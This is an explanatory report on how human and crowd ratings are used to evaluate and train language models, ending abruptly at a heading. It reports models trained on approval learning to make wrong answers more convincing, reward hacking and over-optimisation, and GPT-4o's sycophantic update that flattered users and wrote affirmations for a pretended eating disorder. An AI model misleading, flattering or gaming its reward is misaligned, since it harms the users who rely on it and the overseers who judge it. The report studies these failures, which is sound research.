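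The physicians who made these judgements also knew that the answers came from an AI system. The researchers later had six other physicians rate the AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, and these physicians found no significant difference in accuracy. Three of the original physicians rated the AI answers as significantly less accurate. The two groups were different people, so knowing the source may not explain the whole gap. But if some of the "low accuracy" answers were as good as the doctors', the public was right to rate them alike.

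*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) repeats the comparison with newer chatbots. Five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written in the style of a patient. Their scores differed clearly between the three, and they rated ChatGPT's answers the most accurate and the least potentially harmful. Ten laypeople rated all three chatbots favourably, with little difference between them. Ratings from ten people with an average age of about 25 are weak evidence about patients in general. The laypeople may also have had a good reason for some of their ratings, because they found it harder to understand the ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete, and a patient who misunderstands a correct answer may be no safer than one who reads a simpler but incomplete answer.

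People's expectations of medical advice also affect which chatbot they prefer. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) describes an experiment in urban India in which participants chose between two fictional chatbots, Max and Verity. Verity refused to prescribe medication, and many participants thought a medical consultation should end in some kind of treatment. On a scale where 0 meant choosing Max and 1 meant choosing Verity, participants with more education averaged 0.64 and those with less averaged 0.28. If a developer pooled these votes, the result would depend on how many participants came from each education group.

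Physicians' judgements of medical accuracy deserve more trust than lay ratings, provided the physicians don't know which answers are the AI's. Lay readers are better judges of whether they can understand an answer and would follow it. Developers need those judgements too, particularly when the advice is wrong.

### Experts and crowds on the same comparisons

The medical studies are small, and their lay readers and physicians often answered different questions. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, uses MultiPref, a larger dataset in which crowd raters and experts did the same task. Two crowd raters and two experts each compared the same pairs of answers on a five-point scale. The dataset contains 10,461 comparisons between six models.

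With only two raters in each group, there is often no majority. The two experts on a comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time. Jha therefore focuses on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed and the two crowd raters also agreed. The groups gave different answers in 23.6% of these. Usually one group had called a tie, but in about 265 comparisons (9.2% of the 2,885), the experts and the crowd picked opposite winners. Jha thinks the true rate is probably higher, because raters are more likely to agree on easy cases. Over the whole dataset, the rate ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for settling split votes.

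The 9.2% rate that Jha found could come from chance in which individuals rated which answers, rather than from a difference between experts and crowds. Suppose that in every comparison 80% of all possible raters, expert or not, would choose answer A and 20% would choose answer B. If two pairs of raters are drawn at random and the raters within each pair agree, the two pairs will still name opposite winners 11% of the time. A second dataset, MT-Bench, also suggests that expertise isn't the whole explanation. The benchmark's authors and recruited experts, both well informed, named opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 comparisons.

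If a second expert would disagree half the time, one expert's choice is weak evidence that the other answer is worse, though some of these disagreements are mild, with one expert calling a tie and the other picking a winner. The experts also did not agree much more often than the crowd raters seem to have. In the comparisons where the two experts agreed, the two crowd raters also agreed about 55% of the time. In translation, professional raters had separated good systems from bad much better than crowd raters did, but they had a source text to check and a narrower idea of quality to apply, whereas two experts can reasonably want different things from an answer to an open-ended chatbot question.

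Yet in each dataset, the two groups' labels produced the same ranking of the six models. This can happen because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the crowd wrongly gives model X a win in 50 comparisons and wrongly gives model Y a win in 50 others, 100 labels are wrong but neither win rate changes. Jha also found that the two groups disagreed about as often when the models were far apart in quality as when they were close.

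### Why the ranking might not hold with ten models

Jha argues that the unchanged ranking says more about the size of the board than about the reliability of the labels. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the six models' win rates by anything from −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbours on the board trade places only if the lower one gains on the upper one by more than the gap between them. That depends on the difference between their two changes, which has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. (For two independent changes of the same size, it is the standard deviation of one multiplied by √2.) If the changes follow a normal distribution, the chance that two models with a gap of g points trade places is

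P(swap) = Φ(−g/2.6)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A gap of 4.3 points gives a 5% chance, and a gap of 0.8 points, the smallest on the six-model board, gives 38%.

The six models' win rates span 20.1 points. Ten models spread evenly over that range would have nine gaps of about 2.2 points, and each neighbouring pair would have a 19.5% chance of swapping order. If the swaps are independent, the chance that all nine neighbouring pairs keep their order is 0.805⁹, or about 0.14, so the chance of at least one swap is about 0.86. With twenty models, there are 19 gaps of about 1.1 points, and the chance of at least one swap rises to 0.9997.

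For six evenly spaced models, the same calculation gives a 28% chance that at least one pair would swap. But the gaps on the real board are uneven (11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points), and putting them into the formula gives a chance of about 60%. Jha reports that repeatedly resampling the real comparisons also produced 28%, and treats the match as support for extending the calculation to larger boards. However, resampling reuses the same raters' answers, so it measures something different from a new draw of raters, and the match may be a coincidence. If the 60% figure is closer to the truth, the unchanged ranking was lucky and offers even less reassurance than Jha suggests.

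The 0.86 can also sound worse than it is. On the ten-model board, fewer than two of the nine neighbouring pairs would be expected to swap, and the top two models would swap only about one time in five. The ranking can still show whether a model is near the top or the bottom, but it is unreliable for choosing between two models with adjacent ranks, especially on a large board. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses about 137,000 decisive votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a French government-backed arena. If 116 models were spread over a 20-point range, the average gap would be less than 0.2 points.

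The calculation uses only six models and assumes that each model's change is independent of the others'. If crowds like long answers more than experts do, the models that write long answers will all rise together, and may overtake the rest while keeping their order among themselves.

### LLM judges and the crowd's labels

Developers often replace human raters with an LLM judge and defend the choice by reporting how often it agrees with people. Jha tested whether the agreement rate depends on which people the judge is compared with. The test used three judges that can run on a single workstation, two from the Qwen family and one Gemma model from Google. Each judge compared the answers in 2,500 pairs sampled from MultiPref twice, with the answers in opposite orders. The table covers the comparisons where the judge gave the same verdict both times.

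| Judge | Agreed with experts | Agreed with crowd | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 |

All three judges agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts. If the two groups were interchangeable, a judge should agree with both about equally often, so this is better evidence of a systematic difference between the groups than the 9.2% of cases where they picked opposite winners.

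The lean is small and depends somewhat on the analysis. When Jha included the comparisons where a judge's verdict had changed, the differences fell to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of the three were no longer clearly above zero. A first run of the second judge on half as many comparisons also missed the threshold Jha had set in advance. The cause is unknown. It may be that developers trained these models on crowd workers' preferences, but Jha had no information about their training data and could not test this.

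The order of the answers mattered far more than the choice of human group. When Jha swapped the order, the judges reversed their verdict in 24% to 45% of comparisons. When only the required reply format changed, a judge agreed with its own earlier verdicts 47.2% of the time. Three small models can't represent all judges, and newer or larger ones may be more consistent. Still, anyone claiming that a judge "agrees with humans" needs to specify which humans, the order of the answers and the reply format.

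Agreement also doesn't show that a judge detects what an expert would notice. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compares LLM judges with clinicians on whether a chatbot's medical answer left out something the patient needed. The judges' chance of rating a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one was between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, a hospital using these judges as a filter would have to send more than 90% of all answers to a clinician. The judges' false alarms were usually about gaps that the clinicians considered unimportant. For omissions in medical answers, clinicians' annotations deserve far more trust than these judges, however well a judge predicts which answer a crowd will like.

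### Raters who contradict themselves

Some labels are unreliable because the same person would rate the same thing differently at another time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for raters who had judged the same or nearly the same thing more than once. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness, but gave 0 to a nearly identical request worded differently. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often answer rating questions without a settled preference, as survey researchers have long found with political opinions.

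They also tested whether inconsistent raters change the majority's verdict. Their data came from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which people in the United States rated the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. For each rater, they grouped the requests by theme and calculated how much the scores varied within each theme. They divided this by the variation in random groups of the same rater's scores. A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar requests similar scores, and a ratio near 1 means the themes make no difference to the scores.

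On average, raters below the median ratio scored harm 13.19 points higher than raters above it. The researchers then simulated the small panels common in RLHF by repeatedly drawing five raters for each request and labeling the request harmful if the majority scored it above 50. They report that filtering out the more inconsistent raters changed the majority label on 18.6% of requests.

There is some doubt about how that 18.6% was calculated. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues report that 17 labels changed when they used only the more consistent raters, and 11 when they used only the less consistent ones. Seventeen is 18.6% of about 91 requests, but the combined total of 28 is 18.6% of about 150. If the 18.6% combines both counts, filtering out inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of the labels.

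The flips also don't show that the new labels were better. Requests within a theme can differ in how harmful they are, so a careful rater who distinguishes between them may look inconsistent by this measure. And because the inconsistent raters were more lenient, removing them pushes the labels towards "harmful" whether or not that is correct. The result shows that the choice of raters changes many labels, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They found that age, education, politics and similar traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer can't avoid the problem by recruiting a certain kind of person.

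Other disagreements arise because more than one answer is good. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark answers to questions as acceptable or not. Each question had three answers and was judged by three people. For 85 of 107 questions (79%), a majority accepted at least two answers. For example, a person asked when Malaysia became independent could accept 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

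The 79% mostly reflects how readily participants accepted answers. They accepted 65% of them, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of questions would still have had two or more answers that a majority accepted. So the figure is not evidence that each answer appealed to a particular cultural group, although participants' written reasons suggest that some did. But it does show that a forced choice can label one answer "chosen" and another "rejected" in the training data when most raters found both acceptable.

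### Why a stable ranking does not make the labels safe

A ranking uses only each model's average, while a reward model learns from every label. How much wrong labels harm training depends on whether they follow a pattern.

Random mistakes do limited harm. Suppose one answer's true reward is 1 higher than another's, so people should choose it 73% of the time. If 9.2% of labels flip at random, people appear to choose it 69% of the time, and the best-fitting gap in reward falls from 1 to about 0.79. The reward model underestimates the gap but still puts the answers in the right order. With enough data, it can average out random mistakes much as a ranking does.

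Raters' systematic mistakes don't average out, and they may not show up in a ranking. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions. On 100 of them, model X gives a confident false answer and model Y gives a hesitant correct one. On another 100, the roles are reversed. Crowd raters choose the confident answer in all 200 cases, and fact-checkers choose the correct one. Each model wins 100 of the 200 comparisons with either set of labels, so the ranking is the same. But if a developer trains on the crowd's labels, all 200 examples favor a confident false answer over a correct one.

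The experiment by Hosking and colleagues suggests that real crowd labels contain mistakes of this kind, since raters overlooked more errors when an answer sounded confident. It doesn't show how common these mistakes are in current training data. Jha's warning about reward models is also a conjecture, because only the LLM judges in that study used individual labels. To find out what a model learns from biased labels, researchers would have to train one on them.

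The experts in MultiPref disagreed half the time, so replacing the crowd with experts who answer the same open question is only a partial solution. When an answer makes factual claims, having someone check them is more useful to a developer than collecting more votes. Developers can also let raters mark both answers as acceptable when the choice is a matter of taste. Jha also recommends keeping each rater's labels instead of only the majority's verdict. Two of the four datasets Jha considered couldn't be used to compare groups of raters, because one had only one rater per conversation and the other's publishers had released only combined scores.

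## Training models on human approval

A biased rating does limited damage in an evaluation because it only shifts the scores of existing outputs. When developers train a model on biased ratings, the model produces more of whatever the raters rewarded, including mistakes they overlooked.

In RLHF, a model's later answers can also differ from the ones people compared, because the model learns from answers it generates itself, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Suppose a reward model overrates one answer in 1,000 by 5 points. If a developer averages its scores to evaluate a whole system, the error adds only 0.005 points. But if the developer generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one is overrated, and the developer will probably keep it. Reinforcement learning also favours answers with high scores, including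 overrated ones.

### Noise and bias in the labels

A mistake that most raters share can make a harmful change look like an improvement. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model can add a paragraph of detail to a clinical note. Raters like the detail, which adds 0.4 to the reward. But there is one error for every five added paragraphs, and each error should subtract 3 because a doctor may act on it. An added paragraph therefore makes the note worse by 0.2 on average. Raters notice only one error in five, so they subtract an average of 0.12 instead of 0.6 and score the longer note 0.28 higher.

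True value: 0.4 − (0.2 × 3) = −0.20

Learned reward: 0.4 − (0.2 × 3 × 0.2) = +0.28

The paragraph makes the note worse, but the reward model learns to score the note higher with it. If the learned score gap is 0.28 in every pair, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the longer note a 57% chance of winning. Raters who noticed every error would choose it only 45% of the time. The observed share will typically miss 57% by about five percentage points with 100 comparisons and by about half a point with 10,000. The extra labels make the estimate more precise, but they don't bring it closer to 45%.

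If raters notice a share q of the errors, the learned reward is 0.4 − 0.6q, which is negative only when q exceeds two thirds. The crowd raters in the chatbot experiment by Hosking and colleagues found too few factual errors to reach that share, even in cautious answers. But the threshold depends on the invented numbers. If each error subtracted 10, noticing one in five would bring the learned reward to zero. With the original penalty but half as many errors, the paragraph's true value would be +0.10, and raters would be right to prefer it despite the errors they missed.

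A mistake in the reward also has to vary between answers to do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one is safe. In the clinical example, raters could overlook errors without affecting the ranking if every note contained equally many. The bias does harm because notes with more of the detail that raters like also contain more errors.

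### How training enlarges a small preference

RLHF and direct preference optimisation have the same ideal solution. In that solution, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Suppose the starting model writes the short note and the detailed note equally often, and β is 0.1, a common choice. A learned gap of 0.28 makes the detailed note exp(2.8), or about 16, times as likely as the short one. The trained model would write the detailed note 94% of the time, although raters chose it only 57% of the time. If the raters had noticed every error, the trained model would write it 12% of the time. A real training run may stop well before reaching this solution, but it moves the model in the same direction.

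Raising β to 1 would bring the 94% back down to 57%. It would also weaken everything else the model learns from the labels, such as a preference for clear organization, because the penalty does not separate the raters' biases from their correct judgments.

The scribe votes described earlier, 89 for the AI notes and 74 for the physicians', imply a reward gap of about 0.18 if we ignore the ties. At the same β, training on that gap would take a model that writes the two kinds of note equally often and make it write the AI kind 86% of the time. This is an illustration, not a description of how Suki trains its scribe. A gap this small could be due to chance. More votes could show whether it is, but a developer would still need the hallucination flags to learn anything about the notes' accuracy.

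### Approval that rose without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains on signals of approval and people then judge its answers. They chose two tasks with known correct answers so they could measure approval and correctness separately. In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, from the APPS dataset, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem (34 on average).

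The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They were imitating the evaluators in a pilot study, who mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The correlation between true correctness and the verdicts was only 0.49.

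The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and ten students with programming experience to judge answers the model gave before and after training. The readers had the passage and three minutes for each question. The students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew which version of the model had produced an answer.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
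|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

*Arrows show the change from before RLHF to after it.*

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, but wrong answers became more convincing. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it answered correctly. After the model was trained with the first reward model, readers' verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than chance.

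Less careful checking doesn't seem to explain the increase in evaluators' mistakes. Readers used the full three minutes with both versions of the model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training). Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes after the model was trained. The evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049 for the increase in their error rates.

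Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for correct answers. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the approval-based rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. A second round of approval ratings would not have revealed the problem, because approval had gone up. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who check a few outputs themselves can be misled in the same way. The known answers therefore deserve more trust than the evaluators' approval, for training these models and for judging whether they had improved.

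### What the reward models could see

Ordinary RLHF may not produce an effect this large. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models scored arguments about a story without being given the story. The models could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the story.

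The model being trained was also missing most of the story, because the code cut each passage to its first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) and the average passage was about 5,000 tokens long. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages contained enough information to determine the answer. It judged them insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions, which would leave the model little chance of learning to answer correctly. GPT-4o could be wrong about some of these, but it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when it had the full passage.

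They then repaired one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the reward model based on Arena votes. They gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they withheld the full stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounted for most of the improvement. However, even without the full story, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so that part of the original result also depended on the older model or its prompts.

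The repaired model still got 28% of its answers wrong. A model's wrong answers can become more convincing even as its accuracy improves. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so nobody knows whether people would accept more of the repaired model's wrong answers than before.

Their objections are also weaker for programming. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the programs had a strict length limit. But in a forum version of the critique, they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect there.

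Wen and colleagues reply in the same post that they meant the supervision to be flawed. They argue that real evaluators with a few minutes can't check every claim against a long article either, and that reinforcement learning software commonly cuts off long inputs. They still consider the effect unintended because they didn't instruct the reward models to favour misleading answers. The critics answer that the paper never mentioned the missing stories and presented its training as a standard pipeline.

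The reply is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but not of the claim that it represents standard practice. The human evaluators did accept more wrong answers, so the study is good evidence that training on a signal that can't detect errors can make those errors harder for people to detect. The rise of about 24 percentage points on the reading task should not be taken as an estimate for systems whose raters and reward models have the source. Both teams agree that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead people.

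### Reward over-optimisation

Even if raters made no mistakes, a reward model would learn their judgements imperfectly, and training could exploit its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying people for thousands of new ratings, they replaced human raters with a "gold standard" reward model. They used its choices as labels to train a second reward model, the proxy. They then optimised a language model's answers for the proxy's score and scored those answers with the gold standard.

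The gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy's score kept improving. Researchers call this over-optimisation, an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Gao and colleagues described the gold score as a function of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. At first, the gain in gold score grows roughly with the square root of the divergence, so quadrupling the divergence roughly doubles the gain.

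In this design, the gold standard is correct by definition, so its score falls because the proxy fails to reproduce the labels, not because the raters overlooked something. A model trained on human ratings faces both problems, and collecting more labels reduces only the proxy's errors.

Gao and colleagues report that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't raise the gold score a model could reach at a given divergence. So in their experiments, the penalty could keep a model from drifting too far but couldn't make the same amount of drift more useful.

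In direct preference optimisation and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model, quality can also rise and then fall as training continues (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*). The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimisation recurs across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller improvement. New feedback helps because people judge the model's current answers, but it can't correct an error that the same people keep missing.

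#### How much the labels can support

The amount of preference data limits how far a developer can usefully push a model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the average gain in true quality over the starting model:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the prompt. "Min" means the smaller of the two terms sets the limit.

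The second term arises because the comparisons contain no information about answers that no rater saw, so the expected quality of such an answer is just the average. The model can gain only by favouring answers that appeared in a comparison, and M comparisons contain at most 2M of them. If quality follows a normal distribution, the expected quality of the best of n answers is at most σ√(2 log n) above the average. This limit grows so slowly that, with p equal to 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only 38%. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A developer who allows less change gives up possible gains, and one who allows more risks over-optimisation.

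They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons of answers to 1,000 prompts. A curve based on the square root of the logarithm explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It also fitted when they added random noise to the labels. In their theory, noise can reduce the gain from a given number of comparisons, but the gain still grows in the same way as the data increase.

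This is good evidence that developers can tolerate random noise, but it doesn't cover errors that raters share. The noisy labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so the better answer always has more than a 50% chance of winning. But in the clinical example, the worse note wins 57% of the time. The theory would describe how quickly a model trained on those labels learns to please the raters, not how quickly its notes improve.

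#### When quality falls from the start

Quality does not always rise before it falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes other possibilities, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. The clinical example is a case of immediate decline, because each extra paragraph lowers the note's true value by 0.20. Training for only a short time would limit the damage, but the notes would still get worse from the start.

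*Better Call Reward* (2026) shows how early in training accuracy can fall, using a legal model rewarded by an automatic score rather than by people. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, on a larger set of 320 examples, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on four. Its answers had become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

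No lawyers or clients supplied the reward, so the experiment can't show what training on their approval would do. But in Search Arena, longer answers and answers with more citations also won more votes. A developer relying on votes might not have noticed that this model was getting worse. Checking its answers against the correct ones revealed the decline within the first tenth of the run.

### LLaMA-Clinic

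Preference training can avoid this outcome, especially if raters read the source and correct the errors they find. In *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a model called LLaMA-Clinic to write notes from conversations between doctors and patients. They started with the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, and trained it in several stages, two of which used preference pairs.

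For the earlier set of pairs, the researchers matched a note by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro with the smaller model's note on the same conversation, and always labelled Gemini's as "chosen". In each of three rounds, they reviewed notes by hand to check that Gemini's were generally better. But Gemini's note was still labelled "chosen" if it omitted a symptom that the smaller model had recorded. Every "chosen" note also had Gemini's typical length and wording, whether or not these made it better.

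The researchers measured progress at this stage by how many words the model's notes shared with Gemini's. For the "Assessment and Plan" section, which records the diagnosis and what to do next, the score rose from 0.31 to 0.52 out of 1. This shows that the model learned to write more like Gemini, but word overlap is a poor measure of accuracy, since a wrong dose changes only one word.

For the later pairs, three physicians chose the best and worst of three notes that the model had written about the same conversation. Their instructions were to consider readiness for clinical use, correctness and format. They also edited the best note, fixing factual errors and making other small corrections, before it became the "chosen" example. They did this for two rounds, using 147 conversations. Because the physicians judged the model's current notes rather than old notes by another system, the notes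 they rated were closer to what the model now writes.

The corrections should also make the labels safer. In the clinical example, errors in the extra paragraph subtract 0.6 from its value. If raters correct the share q that they notice, the remaining errors subtract 0.6 × (1 − q), and the paragraph becomes worth having once q is more than one third. Without corrections, raters had to notice two thirds of the errors before the learned reward penalized the paragraph. The one-third threshold assumes that the model learns to write detail as accurate as the corrected notes. Raters who notice only one error in five would still leave too many errors for the paragraph to be worth having.

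After the first round, two of the three physicians reported that the notes had improved significantly and contained fewer hallucinations. This is encouraging, but these are the impressions of people who had helped train the model. The final evaluation didn't include the model from before it was trained on the physicians' choices, so it can't show how much those choices contributed.

Three other physicians conducted that evaluation. They read each of 40 conversations, then scored the notes by LLaMA-Clinic, Gemini and the physicians who had supplied the preferences, which were shown in random order without their authors' names. In 90.4% of the individual evaluations, they rated LLaMA-Clinic's notes "acceptable" or better for accuracy, completeness and readiness for real use.

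LLaMA-Clinic scored slightly higher than the physicians for readiness but slightly lower for accuracy. In the Assessment and Plan section, it led by 0.1 on a five-point scale for readiness (4.2 to 4.1 in the abstract, but 4.1 to 4.0 in the results section). Raters were told to assume, when scoring readiness, that they would proofread and edit the note. Wang and colleagues suggest that doctors may tolerate minor inaccuracies if a note needs fewer edits, which could also explain the Suki preferences.

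The differences are too small to establish this. There were only three raters, and the researchers chose not to run significance tests. Gemini's notes scored highest on all three criteria, so the notes rated most accurate were also rated most ready to use. One physician also assessed the possible harm from notes he had scored below 5 for accuracy or completeness. He rated the extent of harm as "none" for every LLaMA-Clinic and physician note in this group, which suggests that their inaccuracies were minor, although this is only one person's judgement.

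### A nursing-note model trained on the source of each text

Fan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise*, used preference training for a different task, rewriting intensive care nurses' hurried notes in clear, professional language. They trained Mistral-7B, another small model that hospitals can run themselves, using 8,838 notes on heart failure patients from the critical care database MIMIC-III.

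Their 21,210 training pairs came from a fixed ranking of three sources. Texts by an OpenAI GPT model ranked first, Mistral's own texts second and the nurses' original notes last, with 7,070 samples of each. The number of pairs is exactly three times 7,070, which suggests that they compared every combination, including Mistral's version with the original. The abstract describes the GPT texts as "expert-verified", but the researchers acknowledge in the limitations section that they created the pairs "without human expert validation". Even if experts checked the texts, the labels came from the ranking, not from clinicians choosing between two notes.

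This ranking could reward hallucinations. Fan and colleagues report that, before preference training, Mistral sometimes invented findings, such as air trapped under the skin, which the nurse's note never mentioned. If the pairs compared Mistral's versions with the nurses' originals, the text with the invented finding would be labeled "chosen" and the accurate note "rejected". Collecting more such pairs would not fix the problem, because the label depends on who wrote the text rather than on what it contains.

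Clinical experts nevertheless scored the trained model well above the original Mistral. They reviewed 100 notes from each group, including a comparison group written by experienced clinicians.

| Quality (0–100) | Mistral | After preference training | GPT with expert checking | Clinicians' notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.2 | 79.6 | 94.1 | 98.0 |
| Completeness | 62.8 | 77.3 | 92.7 | 97.5 |
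| Logical consistency | 67.4 | 81.5 | 95.3 | 98.3 |
| Readability | 76.1 | 87.2 | 96.8 | 99.0 |
| Structural clarity | 83.7 | 89.7 | 95.9 | 98.5 |

Training closed about half of the gap between Mistral and the GPT texts on every measure, so there is no sign in the scores that the model improved its style at the expense of accuracy. The trained model still scored below the clinicians, by 18 points for accuracy and 20 for completeness, and Fan and colleagues conclude that such a model needs human oversight.

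However, the accuracy scores may not measure whether a rewritten note is faithful to the original. In one example, Fan and colleagues list an accuracy score of 60 for the original note and 65.2 for Mistral's rewrite. The rewrite is based only on the original, so it could not score higher if the scores measured faithfulness. The experts may have been judging how professional each text seemed. If the 60 is typical of the nurses' notes, the trained model scored higher than the notes nurses wrote during their shifts but lower than the ones clinicians wrote for the study.

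The same example gives another reason for doubt. The nurse had recorded the settings of a patient's ventilator (breathing machine) as 50% oxygen and a pressure of 22 for each breath in. The trained model wrote that staff had lowered the oxygen from 60%, and it gave the pressure as 7.5, which was the value of a different setting. It also invented starting values for that pressure and for the timing of the breaths. Mistral's version before training had confused the names of some settings but had not invented any starting values. Fan and colleagues use the example to illustrate improved accuracy, though they acknowledge elsewhere that the trained model kept some false starting values.

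One example can't show that training made such errors more common, and the researchers report that it made them rarer overall. But the original note is a better guide to whether a rewrite is faithful than either the ranking or the accuracy scores, and checking each number against it would be simple. A developer could correct the numbers before using the text as a "chosen" example, as the physicians did for LLaMA-Clinic, or build the check into a rubric-based reward.

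## The GPT-4o update that tested well with users and was withdrawn

Developers can also train a model on the reactions of its own users, who far outnumber any panel of hired raters. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Users who tried the update before its general release seemed to like it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear.

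OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. The first was *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which a copy on the company's community forum dates to 29 April. A fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. It says that the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

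Besides flattery, OpenAI lists "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions" among the update's unintended effects. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example from Bloomberg. A user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and it wrote them.

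### How the update changed the reward

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for model behavior. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory of past conversations and brought in more recent data.

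In its first account, OpenAI mainly blamed a focus on "short-term feedback". In the second, it said that each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested individually. Its early assessment was that the changes together may have caused the problem by weakening the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how this could happen. A user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. One answer points out the flaw and another praises the plan. The primary reward favours the frank answer by 0.4, and the thumbs reward favours the praise by 0.6. If the thumbs reward has weight w, the frank answer's total lead is

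0.4 − 0.6w

At a weight of 0.5, the frank answer still leads by 0.1. Suppose a change to memory then makes the praise more personal, which cuts the frank answer's lead on the primary reward to 0.2. The frank answer would still win without the thumbs reward, but with both changes it trails by 0.1, and training starts to favour the praise. OpenAI has not published its real weights, but the example shows why testing each change separately may not reveal their combined effect.

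### Why OpenAI released it

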